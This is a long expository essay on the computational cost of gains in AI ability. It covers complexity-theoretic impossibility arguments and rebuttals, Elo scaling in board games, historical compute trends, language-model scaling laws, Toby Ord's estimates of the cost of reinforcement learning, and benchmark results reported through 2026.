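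One reader of *10 quick takes about AGI* suggested that intelligence eventually comes down to searching for answers by trial and error, so the explosion in the number of possibilities would act as a soft limit. The post's author replied that humans have designed engines and computer processors without trying an intractable number of designs, and called this weak evidence that other technologies are within reach too. Another commenter objected that the uncertainty added by approximations accumulates. If each of a plan's 100 steps has an independent 99% chance of success, the chance that they all succeed is about 37%. An agent can reduce this problem by checking its progress and revising the plan, but only if its mistakes are visible and reversible.

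### Whether building a more intelligent system has a complexity class

Complexity classes apply to problems with inputs of increasing size and a definite rule for what counts as a correct answer, and "build a more intelligent system" has neither. Naam suggested that the task's difficulty might grow with the square, the cube or an exponential function of the intelligence level sought, but no theorem supports any of these assumptions. Adams's point about definitions also applies, because if intelligence is too vague for theorems about what it can achieve, it is too vague for a theorem about how hard it is to increase.

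Some parts of the work do have a complexity class. Finding the weights that make a neural network fit its training data as well as possible is NP-hard, even for some very small networks. But AI developers settle for weights that are good enough, which they find by adjusting the weights in many small steps that each reduce the error a little. The complexity theorist raised the possibility that designing intelligent systems is so hard that an AI with far more computing power than its human designers would still need a century to improve its own design by a factor of two. That could be true, but only evidence about how much computation actual improvements take could establish it.

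Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, tried to prove a hardness result for the whole enterprise. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to create human-like AI by machine learning. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D, which pairs situations with human behaviours. The data contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, including methods not yet invented. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, such that

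Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

Here s is a situation described in at most n bits, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that a human might show in that situation. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of guessing at random. If 10 out of 1,000 behaviours are human-like, guessing succeeds 1% of the time. The program has to beat guessing by a margin ε(n), which can be very small but must not shrink faster than every fixed power of 1/n. A margin of 1/n² is allowed, which is one in a million when n is 1,000. Dr Ingenia's method also doesn't have to find such a program every time.

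The proof depends on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. A computer receives samples from a distribution and must decide whether some efficient program of limited size predicts the answers perfectly or no program of that size does noticeably better than chance. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this problem is intractable. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that a fast method for Dr Ingenia's task would make Perfect-vs-Chance easy, because one could run the method on the samples several times, test the resulting programs on new samples and see whether any beat chance. Since Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, no such fast method can exist.

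They conclude that any attempt to match human behaviour in realistically complex situations would consume astronomical resources, and that AI systems produced in the next few decades will be "decoys" that differ greatly from human minds. They argue that dividing the mind into separate abilities would not help, because engineers who could efficiently model and combine the parts would have an efficient method for the whole. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, repeats the conclusion and adds that the sun will die before machine learning produces human-level AI. If this were correct, a few dozen doublings of compute would not help Dr Ingenia.

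*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) objects that D changes meaning during the argument. The task description defines D as the distribution of human behaviour, but the proof allows D to be any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently. Some of these are nothing like human behaviour, such as one that generates its answers with a cryptographic function designed to be unpredictable. The proof therefore shows that no efficient method can learn everything, which theorists have known since the 1980s. It does not show that human behaviour is one of the things that cannot be learned efficiently.

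To show that the proof must be wrong, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour in it with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that neural networks learned to classify well more than a decade ago. The same proof would then show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, and that even learning to tell dark images from bright ones is. He compares the mistake to calling a particular SAT problem intractable because SAT is NP-hard, when a polynomial-time method can solve that problem if each of its clauses has only two conditions.

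A repaired proof would need a precise mathematical description of human-like behaviour and would have to account for inductive bias, a learning method's built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others. For example, networks whose structure suits natural images learn them easily, even though no method can learn arbitrary images. One could defend the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, including unlearnable ones. Guerzhoy answers that human working memory is limited, and that learning may become easier if the data include the intermediate steps people write down. He does not claim to have proved that human-level AI is feasible.

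His objection shows that van Rooij and colleagues have not proved their conclusion. Ordinary observation also counts against it, because they set a very low bar and language models already predict the next word of unseen human text far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that apparent likeness to humans breaks down under rigorous testing and cannot extend to more complex situations. That is a prediction about future systems, and the test results have to support it. Their theorem is also about imitating people, and an AI could become better than humans at research or engineering without reproducing the full range of human behaviour.

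Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue for a different kind of impossibility in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They say human intelligence arises from complex systems whose behaviour no mathematical model can adequately capture, with or without computers. They reject rising benchmark scores as counterevidence because, they say, the tests are flawed and the training data contained the test questions. Programs such as AlphaFold and AlphaGo are nevertheless very useful without an exact model of their subject. But if Landgrebe and Smith are right, no amount of extra compute would produce human-level AI, because there would be no adequate model to run.

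## Measuring levels of ability, and what they cost in games and simulations

Researchers need a scale of ability to measure how much compute the next level takes, and no accepted scale exists for intelligence in general. Games come closest to providing one. Programs can play each other thousands of times to show which is stronger, and researchers can count the operations each one used. Weather forecasts and similar simulations allow comparable measurements, because researchers can check them against what happened.

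### Elo as a logarithm of odds

The Elo system predicts the result of a game from the difference between two ratings. Player A's expected score against player B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_B − r_A)/400)),

where r_A and r_B are the ratings, a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 10/11, or odds of ten to one. A lead of 800 points gives odds of a hundred to one, and 1,200 points a thousand to one. Adding a fixed number of points always multiplies the odds by the same factor, so Elo is a logarithmic scale of odds.

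Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, work out what this means for compute. They give each player a strength γ, such that A beats B with probability γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B). A player of strength 3 then beats a player of strength 1 in three games out of four. The rating is r = 400 · log₁₀ γ. If each tenfold increase in compute C adds c points to the rating, strength grows as

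γ ∝ C^(c/400).

If steady gains in Elo require exponentially more compute, the odds of winning therefore follow a power law in compute. Suppose a program gains 400 points with each tenfold increase in compute and plays a fixed opponent that starts out as its equal. Each 400-point gain takes ten times as much additional compute as the one before. Over three such gains, the program's odds of winning rise from 1 to 10, 100 and 1,000, in direct proportion to compute, so returns measured in odds don't diminish. Its share of wins rises from 50% to 91%, 99% and 99.9%, so by that measure the last increase seems to add almost nothing.

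*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such choices can affect a conclusion. It compares an AI developer whose spending on compute grows exponentially with one whose budget stays fixed, while both benefit from better chips and algorithms. The paper proves that the gap between the two eventually shrinks to nothing on any scale with an upper limit. On a scale without a limit, the gap generally lasts unless scores grow more slowly than log log C. Chess illustrates both cases. Any budget smartphone can now beat a world champion, so extra compute no longer affects the win rate against humans, but the best engines may keep gaining strength relative to each other for many more orders of magnitude of compute.

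The same problem arises outside games. If a task has n steps that must all succeed, and each step fails independently with probability ε, the longest task with an even chance of success has about 0.69/ε steps. Cutting ε from 1% to 0.5% raises each step's success rate only from 99% to 99.5%, but it doubles the length of that task from about 69 steps to 138.

Whether returns to compute diminish therefore depends partly on the scale used to measure ability. Every scale that ranks programs in the same order gives the same answer about which of two programs is better. It also gives the same factor by which compute has to grow to get from one recognisable performance to another, such as from beating a beginner to beating the world champion. The compute needed to reach a milestone is therefore a firmer quantity than the compute needed to become "twice as good", which changes with the scale.

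Elo also has weaknesses. It assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C. This isn't always true, and in rock-paper-scissors the ratings predict nothing. Elo curves are also smooth partly because of the scale itself. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) converts results on single-player tasks into Elo ratings by simulating two-player games between the programs, because average scores on such tasks may not change smoothly as compute increases.

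### Hex on boards of different sizes

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) varied both compute and problem size, using the game Hex. Two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The rules are the same on a board of any size, so an experimenter can make the game harder without changing anything else.

Jones trained about 200 models on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 using AlphaZero, a DeepMind algorithm that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The network suggests moves, the search improves on them, and the network learns from games that the combined system plays against itself. The networks ranged from one layer with a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and used about 700 million games to rate them. The rating scale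 had a known top because MoHex, another program, plays perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9, and the best models played on a par with it.

For each board size, Jones then plotted the best rating reached with each amount of training compute. The curve starts flat at the level of random play, climbs in a nearly straight line as compute multiplies, and flattens again at perfect play. On the climb, each tenfold increase in compute adds about 500 Elo points. From this, Jones derives the rule of thumb that a program with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of their games. Two-thirds is slightly low, because 500 points per tenfold increase is about 150 per doubling, which gives about 70% of games.

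Perfect play takes about seven times as much compute for each step up in board size. This factor comes from the slopes of the fitted lines: with compute held fixed, one step up in size lowers the rating by about 430 points, while a tenfold increase in compute raises it by about 510. Offsetting one step therefore takes 10^(430/510), or about 7, times as much compute. Going up the six steps from the smallest board to the largest multiplies the compute needed by about 118,000.

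If each step in board size requires 7 times more compute, a thousandfold increase in compute allows log 1,000 / log 7, or about 3.6, more steps, and a millionfold increase allows 7.1. The factor of 7 is somewhat uncertain. Jones also rated the models using only their games against a single top model, to check that intransitive results had not distorted the ratings. That fit was noisier, and its slopes imply a factor of about 9.6, which would reduce the two figures to 3.1 and 6.1.

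A sevenfold increase in compute is small compared with the growth in possible board arrangements. Going from 8 × 8 to 9 × 9 adds 17 cells, each of which can be empty or hold either player's token, so the number of arrangements grows by a factor of 3^17, or about 129 million. Jones's models avoided most of that growth because they only had to match a perfect player in sampled games, not prove the right move in every position. If the factor of seven held up to a 19 × 19 board, which nobody has shown, perfect play there would take about 280 million times as much compute as on a 9 × 9 board, or 28 doublings.

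The curves from small boards predicted those from larger ones, and the predictions improved as Jones added more sizes to the fit. Jones had wondered whether performance would jump, as it might if a model learned a key idea all at once, but found no jumps. However, Hex has very simple rules, and training on the largest board took a little under three hours on one graphics card, so the experiment can't rule out jumps in harder problems.

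### What blind repetition would earn

Jones compares the two-thirds rule to a game in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent wins two-thirds of the time. Hex programs might similarly choose from pools of strategies proportional to their compute, with the better strategy winning. On the present evidence, Jones regards the resemblance as only a coincidence.

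Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, prove a general version. Suppose one solver makes n independent attempts at a task and keeps the best, while another makes m attempts. The best of all n + m attempts is equally likely to be any one of them, so the first solver made it with probability n/(n + m). Those odds of n to m put the first solver 400 · log₁₀(n/m) Elo points ahead, however the quality of the attempts varies. Repetition alone therefore adds exactly 400 points per tenfold increase in compute, provided that something can pick out the best attempt. Liu and colleagues use this as a benchmark for language-model agents, which beat it early in a task and later fall below it.

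Hex programs beat it during training, at 500 points. They can also gain strength from more search during a game. Jones found that for each tenfold increase in training compute, a program can reach the same rating with about a fifteenth of the search per move, until it considers only a single position. Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training, because search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

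Search can make a fixed network much stronger. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a small chess model that rated 1,658 without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, measured against a ladder of opponents based on the chess engine Stockfish. If play without search is counted as one search, the rating rose by an average of about 320 points for each tenfold increase in searches.

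### Where the gains stop

Neumann and Gros repeated the training experiment with two other games. In Connect Four, players drop tokens into an upright grid and try to line up four. In Pentago, they try to line up five and end each turn by rotating one quarter of the board. The researchers rated 1,326 Connect Four agents and 714 Pentago agents. In both games, strength grew as compute to the power of 0.55, or 220 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute. An agent with twice its opponent's compute would win about 59% of their games.

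Neumann and Gros could not explain why the same increase in compute added less than half as many points in their games as in Hex. The games differ, and Jones varied both the depth and width of the networks, while Neumann and Gros varied only the width. They also left most of the algorithm's settings untuned and expect that tuning could change the exponents. The compute needed for a step therefore depends on both the method and the game.

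Both lines ended at perfect play, which no amount of intelligence can improve on. The largest Connect Four networks came within ten points of a program that solves the game exactly, and making them larger did not improve their play. A ceiling like this limits a machine's advantage over people only if people are already close to it. In chess, nobody knows how strong perfect play would be, and programs have kept improving long after passing the human champions.

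Progress can also stop before agents reach perfect play. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, trained agents to play checkers and Oware, a game in which players gradually remove pieces from the board. Ratings rose with the size of the network up to a point and then fell. The Oware agents had not reached perfect play, since agents trained with different settings reached higher ratings. The largest Oware networks kept improving at positions near the end of the game, which recur often because few pieces are left, but lost some of what they had learned about openings. The gains did not make up for the loss, because even a simple search can handle the last few moves. An agent may therefore need a better training method before more compute helps.

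### Chess programs, weather forecasts and proteins

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, looked for the same relationship in historical records from five fields. They compared performance with the logarithm of the computing power used:

| Field | Gain with each tenfold increase in computing power | Data points | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
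| Chess | 242 Elo points | 31 | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 104 | 49% |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | a third of a degree Fahrenheit less error | 22 | 94% |
| Protein-structure prediction | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale | 5 | 87% |
| Offshore oil drilling by BP | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 33 | 85%, after removing the trend over time |

The history of chess programs is the closest thing to a direct test of the sceptical argument. The number of positions a program has to evaluate grows exponentially with how far ahead it looks. With ten possible moves per turn, it has to evaluate 10,000 positions to look four turns ahead and a million to look six turns ahead. Between 1957 and 2019, chess programs increased their computing power about 10^8 times, or just under 27 doublings, and went from novice to superhuman. By July 2021, the best program had a rating 665 points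 above the highest any human had achieved. At 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power, or 73 per doubling, that lead corresponds to about nine doublings, although ratings from human and computer competitions are not strictly comparable.

In chess, a few dozen doublings of compute covered the range from beginner to far beyond the world champion. Trends in different games are easier to compare as odds. The last column shows the odds a program would have against an opponent that was once its equal, after a thousandfold increase in the program's compute, if the trend held that far.

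| Game or rule | Elo points per tenfold increase | Expected score with twice the compute | Odds after a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex (Jones) | 500 | 70% | 5,600 to 1 |
| Best of independent attempts (Liu and colleagues) | 400 | 67% | 1,000 to 1 |
| Go, historical (Thompson and colleagues) | 246 | 60% | 70 to 1 |
| Chess, historical (Thompson and colleagues) | 242 | 60% | 65 to 1 |
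| Connect Four and Pentago (Neumann and Gros) | 220 | 59% | 45 to 1 |

The odds grow faster than compute in Hex but more slowly in the other four games, so returns in those four diminish even when measured in odds.

The historical figures are correlations and don't isolate the contribution of compute. Algorithms improved during the same decades as machines got faster, so the slope of a line fitted to past programs includes some of the gains from algorithms. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that a modern chess program could have matched the world champion Garry Kasparov on an ordinary 1994 computer. Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat him in 1997, could evaluate 200 million positions per second.

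Thompson and colleagues nevertheless argue that computing power caused much of the improvement. Engineers in these fields run experiments before they buy new machines. A weather agency, for example, can give a calculation two hours instead of the usual one-hour limit and see whether the forecast improves. The owners of these systems have also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on them, which would be strange if the extra power made no difference. Both arguments are good evidence that compute helps, but not of how much. Chess provides a more direct check, because Deep Blue's team, when planning its hardware, expected about 200 Elo points from each tenfold increase in speed, which is not far below the historical 242.

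The other fields give weaker evidence. In Go, half of the variation is unrelated to computing power, and a new search method in 2006 brought a marked improvement. For proteins, Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers and found usable figures for only five systems. One was the first AlphaFold, whose compute they had to estimate from that of another program. AlphaFold 2 also differed from its predecessors in design, so we cannot attribute its success to compute alone. For oil, Thompson and colleagues planned to study four companies but dropped three because the data were too sparse or looked unreliable.

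Even a close fit to past data can leave the computing power needed for the next improvement very uncertain. The average error in US temperature forecasts three days ahead fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. If each tenfold increase in computing power keeps removing a third of a degree, halving the error again will take about 30,000 times more, or 15 doublings. But Thompson and colleagues also fitted a power law to the same data, in which each tenfold increase removes about 8% of the remaining error. It fits almost as well, explaining 92% of the variation compared with 94% for the first fit. At that rate, halving the error takes about 300 million times more computing power, or 28 doublings.

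The straight line can't continue indefinitely, since nine more tenfold increases would bring the error to zero. The protein trend is even closer to its limit. AlphaFold 2 scored about 92 out of 100, which leaves room for little more than one further gain of 6.7 points.

### Neurons as a rough scale

No tournament ranks different species, so comparing them requires another measure. Besides the mouse, the cat and the human, Gwern's neuron counts include 250,000 for a fly, 16 million for a frog and almost 4 billion for a capuchin monkey. The human total of 86 billion is 344,000 times the fly's, or about 18 doublings. It is about ten doublings above the mouse's and between four and five above the capuchin's.

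Gwern takes these figures as a sign of diminishing returns. He adds that animal psychologists keep finding the roots of human behaviours in other species, which suggests that humans may not be so far ahead on an absolute scale. Evolution still kept producing larger brains, which had enormous consequences for the rest of the planet.

The comparison has serious faults as a scale of ability. It includes no number for intelligence, so the diminishing returns are only an impression. Neuron counts also put some species in the wrong order. An elephant has 267 billion neurons, three times as many as a human. Gwern suggests that its huge body uses many of them, and anatomists have found that nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, a region closely involved in controlling movement. The star-nosed mole has almost twice as many neurons as the mouse but isn't obviously more intelligent.

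Neuron counts don't measure compute either, because the number of operations a brain performs also depends on how many connections each neuron has and how often it fires, and a human brain spends many more years learning than a mouse's. Enlarging a fly's brain 344,000 times without changing its design might not produce anything like human intelligence, and a better design than ours might need far fewer neurons.

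## What a step in ability costs in language models

Most mental work has no winner, unlike a game, so researchers who want to relate a language model's ability to compute usually start by measuring how well it predicts text. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Its loss is the average of −ln p over text that was not in its training data, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of e^−3, or about 5%, for the right token.

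### From compute to prediction error

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), researchers at OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, related loss to training compute C by a power law:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.054,

where C₀ is a constant. Ten times more compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.054, or about 0.88, which is a reduction of 12%. A model with a loss of 3 would improve to 2.65 with ten times the compute, to 2.07 with a thousand times and to 1.42 with a million times. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.054), or about 380,000, times more compute, which is 18.5 doublings.

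The compute needed therefore grows as the 18.5th power of 1/L. Complexity theorists would class this growth as polynomial, and therefore "efficient", although in practice it is very steep.

The formula has no lower limit on loss, but real text has one. Nobody can be certain which of several suitable words a writer will choose, so even a perfect model would make some errors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the more general form

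L(C) = L∞ + A · C^−α,

where L∞ is the floor, A is a constant and α is the exponent. Leaving out the floor can make the exponent look less than half its true size, according to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026). A comparison of published exponents in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) includes a 2022 study for which α is 0.05 without a floor and 0.154 with one.

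With an exponent of 0.154, halving the avoidable part of the loss, which is the part above the floor, takes about 90 times more compute, or 6.5 doublings. If the floor is 1.7 and a model's loss is 2.1, 90 times more compute would bring the loss down to 1.9. That cuts the total loss by less than 10% but the avoidable part by half. No amount of compute could halve the total loss to 1.05, because that is below the floor. Halving the error can therefore take 90 times more compute, take hundreds of thousands of times more, or be impossible, depending on the fitted curve and on whether one counts the total loss or only the avoidable part.

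The exponent may also change with scale. In the experiments in *Logarithmic-time Schedules*, the fast early gains had an exponent of about 0.115, and the slower gains at larger scale had one of about 0.032. The OpenAI researchers found that their equations contradicted each other far beyond the model sizes they had tested, and they expected their predictions to fail before that point.

A better training method often changes only the constant in the scaling law. If a method reaches the same loss with a third of the compute, the OpenAI formula implies that it would lower the loss by about 6% with the same compute, but halving the loss again would still require multiplying compute by as much as before. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) argues that if the exponents are fixed, researchers should try to understand these constants. It also describes a rival view, in which the exponent comes from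 the data. Some skills and facts occur far more often in text than others, and a model that learns the common ones first will improve along a power law. On that view, different data or a different architecture could change the exponent too.

### From prediction error to ability

A small reduction in average loss can accompany a large change in what a model can do, because most tokens are easy to predict. Suppose one token in a hundred is the answer to a problem, and the probability a model gives to the right answer rises from 5% to 90%. If nothing else changes, the average loss falls by ln(0.90/0.05)/100, or about 0.03. For a model with a loss of 2, that is a reduction of 1.4%, which takes about 30% more compute under the OpenAI formula. But the improvement may not fall on the tokens that matter, since the same 1.4% could come from slightly better guesses about punctuation.

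Developers therefore also use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. A benchmark can make steady progress look sudden. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale by assuming that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(a − d))),

where a is the model's ability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and s sets how sharply scores respond to ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Scores barely move while ability is far below the difficulty, rise quickly as it passes, and then level off near 100%.

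Ho and colleagues compared their scale with time horizons, which measure the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, judged by how long people take over it. They found that

time horizon ≈ exp(3.69a − 4.58),

which accounts for 85% of the variation. A fixed gain in ability therefore multiplies the length of task. They put OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at 1.60 and GPT-5, released in 2025, at 2.65. The difference corresponds to tasks about 48 times longer.

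The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version of this measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, scores 130 points and GPT-5 scores 150. Each doubling of task length corresponds to roughly 4.5 ECI points.

Epoch AI's table includes several model families, each with models of different sizes from one developer. Size means the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. If a developer trains every model in a family on the same amount of text, training compute grows in proportion to size, so comparing the models gives a rough estimate of how much more compute a step in ability takes when the method hardly changes.

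| Models compared, by number of parameters | Increase in size | Gain in ECI points | Gain per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion to 70 billion | 10 times | 15.2 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5 billion to 7 billion | 4.7 times | 10.4 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion to 32 billion | 4.6 times | 6.5 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion to 70 billion | 8.8 times | 10.1 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion to 405 billion | 5.8 times | 3.5 | 5 |

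If ten times more compute adds 15 points, task length grows about tenfold too, but if it adds only 5 points, task length just doubles. The gains shrink in both families where small and large models can be compared, which suggests that enlarging a model without improving the method helps less and less. The evidence is weak, though, because Epoch AI's 90% intervals for the two largest Llama 3.1 models overlap, and the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored slightly below the 13-billion one. The formula for task length also comes from much more capable models than these.

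### The scaling paradox and the logarithm of resources

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, has written a series of essays on these costs. "The Scaling Paradox" contrasts the huge success of larger models with the extremely poor returns in the scaling laws that inspired them. In an online discussion of the series (Tremlett and Ord, 2026, *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*), Ord used an exponent of 0.05, at which halving the loss takes 20 doublings of compute. He argued that inputs cannot keep growing exponentially forever, and that their growth may be hiding basic deficiencies in how AI systems learn.

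Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a similar relationship in February 2025 but drew the opposite conclusion. In *Three Observations*, he wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". If so, each equal gain in intelligence requires multiplying resources by the same factor. He added that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year, and that the value of steadily increasing intelligence grows faster than exponentially. He therefore saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

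Altman's logarithm is compatible with the power law. When the exponent is small, C^−α is close to 1 − α ln C over a moderate range, so multiplying compute by a given factor removes a similar amount of loss each time. Over a thousandfold increase, the logarithmic approximation predicts a 37% fall in loss and the power law a 31% fall. Altman and Ord roughly agree on how much compute progress requires, but disagree about whether the progress is worth it.

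Suppose each tenfold increase in resources adds one unit of intelligence, and each unit multiplies the value of the AI's work by g. If g is 5, spending ten times as much creates only five times as much value, so value per dollar halves, whereas if g is 20, it doubles. If value grows super-exponentially with intelligence, g itself keeps rising and would eventually exceed 10, whatever it was at the start. Altman's case for more investment depends on the claim that value grows this way, but he gave no data for it.

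OpenAI later published graphs in which its compute and its revenue both roughly tripled each year. Ord doubted that the extra compute caused the extra revenue, because revenue depends on compute in a messy way, through ability, customers and competitors. The two would have had to stay almost exactly proportional even as the company changed how it used its compute. He thought it more likely that revenue determined how much compute OpenAI could afford, and he did not expect that ten times more compute in one of those years would have brought in ten times the revenue.

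Altman's claim about falling prices has better support. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two OpenAI models that each solved about 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. One needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025, and the other needed about 5 million that December. After accounting for the price per token, the cost fell about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates an overall decline of five- to tenfold a year, but cautions that benchmarks may overstate the ability of small, cheap models.

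### The price of reinforcement learning

Until 2024, most of the compute for a leading language model went into pre-training, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of text. Developers then began to add much more reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. This produced "reasoning models", which write out a long chain of thought before answering and so use more inference compute. In the November 2025 paper *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord tried to estimate how much compute a gain in ability takes by each route.

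He began with two graphs that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both plot scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, against compute on a logarithmic axis. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raises the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raises it only from about 33% to 66%.

The RL line is about half as steep as the inference line, so the same gain takes twice as many orders of magnitude of compute. Ord concluded that going from 20% to 80% takes about 100 times more inference compute or 10,000 times more RL compute. The scores he read from the first RL graph imply a somewhat smaller increase in RL compute. They rose 33 points over two orders of magnitude, and at that rate a 60-point gain would take about 3.6 orders of magnitude, or some 4,000 times more compute. A later OpenAI graph is closer to his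 figure, showing a rise from about 26% to 88% across o1 and its successor o3 over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute.

Comparisons between finished models also fit his rule. OpenAI gave o3 about ten times as much RL as o1, and o3 matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 used about a third of o3's tokens on two other benchmarks. That would fit another tenfold increase in RL, but OpenAI has not published how much RL it gave GPT-5.

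Ord estimated how much RL it would take to match the gain from one GPT generation to the next. From GPT-1 to GPT-4, each model used about 100 times more pre-training compute than the one before. He cited two estimates, one of them Jones's from Hex, that 100 times more training improves performance about as much as 1,000 times more inference. Since RL takes twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain, matching one generation's gain with RL alone would take about a million times more RL compute.

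Jones's own result equates ten times more training with about 15 times more search, so 100 times more training is equivalent to about 225 (15²) times more inference, not 1,000. Doubling the orders of magnitude then gives about 50,000 (225²) times more RL.

| Use of compute | Increase needed to go from 20% to 80% on a benchmark | Increase needed for one GPT generation (Ord) | The same, using Jones's ratio |
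|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | not estimated | 100 times | 100 times |
| Inference | 100 times | 1,000 times | 225 times |
| Reinforcement learning | 10,000 times | 1,000,000 times | 50,000 times |

The corrected figure is 20 times smaller, or about 15.6 doublings instead of 20. It is still far too large to be practical once RL accounts for most of the training cost. Applying either figure to language models is also a guess, because the exchange rate comes from a board game.

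RL was a good investment at first because developers started with so little of it. If RL adds 1% to the cost of pre-training, ten times more RL raises the total only from 1.01 to 1.10 times the pre-training cost. If RL already costs as much as pre-training, ten times more raises the total from 2 to 11 times, a 5.5-fold increase. The next tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by about nine. Ord thought that xAI, which makes the Grok models, had reached the point of spending as much on RL as on pre-training in July 2025, and that its rivals were not far behind. He estimated that developers had already increased RL about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. A second millionfold increase would multiply that cost by about a million. He calculated that for Grok 4 this would mean replacing each of the 200,000 processors in a data centre with five whole data centres,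 and then using five years of the world's electricity.

He forecast that 10 or 100 times more RL might bring "another jump or two" in reasoning beyond GPT-5, after which cheap gains from RL would end. More inference compute would still be available, but users would have to pay for it every time.

The slope of the RL graph is the least certain part of Ord's estimate. OpenAI removed the numbers from the axis in one version of the o1 graph, and Epoch AI notes that Ord relies on few data points. Epoch AI also cites an experiment, with far less compute than OpenAI used, in which one RL method had more than twice the slope of another. Doubling the slope halves the orders of magnitude of compute needed for the same gain, which would reduce Ord's factor of 10,000 to 100 and his factor of a million to 1,000. Because the compute needed rises so steeply, a moderate improvement in method can save more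 compute than any developer could buy, which makes his estimate very sensitive to the slope.

### The forecast against 2026

The ECI shows no slowdown in 2026, as there might have been if gains from RL had nearly run out in late 2025. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, and no model beat it over the next two months. Epoch AI's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship, lists a score of 167. That is 17 points above GPT-5, which was released 13 months earlier, or a gain of about 16 points a year.

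We can use Ord's account to estimate roughly how much RL alone might have added. The ECI rose by 4.4 points from o1 to o3 and by 2.9 from o3 to GPT-5, and he associated each step with ten times more RL. Two more such steps would add about 7 points. The actual gain was more than twice that, so either RL became more productive or much of the improvement came from something else.

This is evidence against an imminent stall in AI progress as a whole, but Ord did not predict one. In February 2026 he wrote in the discussion thread that he expected only "a bit of slowdown" that year, because developers still had room for roughly 100 times more RL. He expected appreciable slowing in 2027 or later. He also acknowledged that a new way of using compute might take over when the current ones ran out.

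ARC-AGI-3 shows how fast scores on a single benchmark can rise. It measures how well an AI can work out what to do in unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which humans can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, the best of the leading models scored 0.5% at its release in March 2026, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July. In September the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to the test. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which allows a like-for-like comparison between companies, and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the model's context.

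One model got two scores that far apart on the same day, so a large step in measured ability can come without any extra training. The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months also looks more dramatic than the change on the ECI, where Claude Opus 4.6, the model that scored 0.5%, was only about 12 points below Astra. The S-shaped formula predicts this difference, because scores rise steeply as ability passes a benchmark's difficulty.

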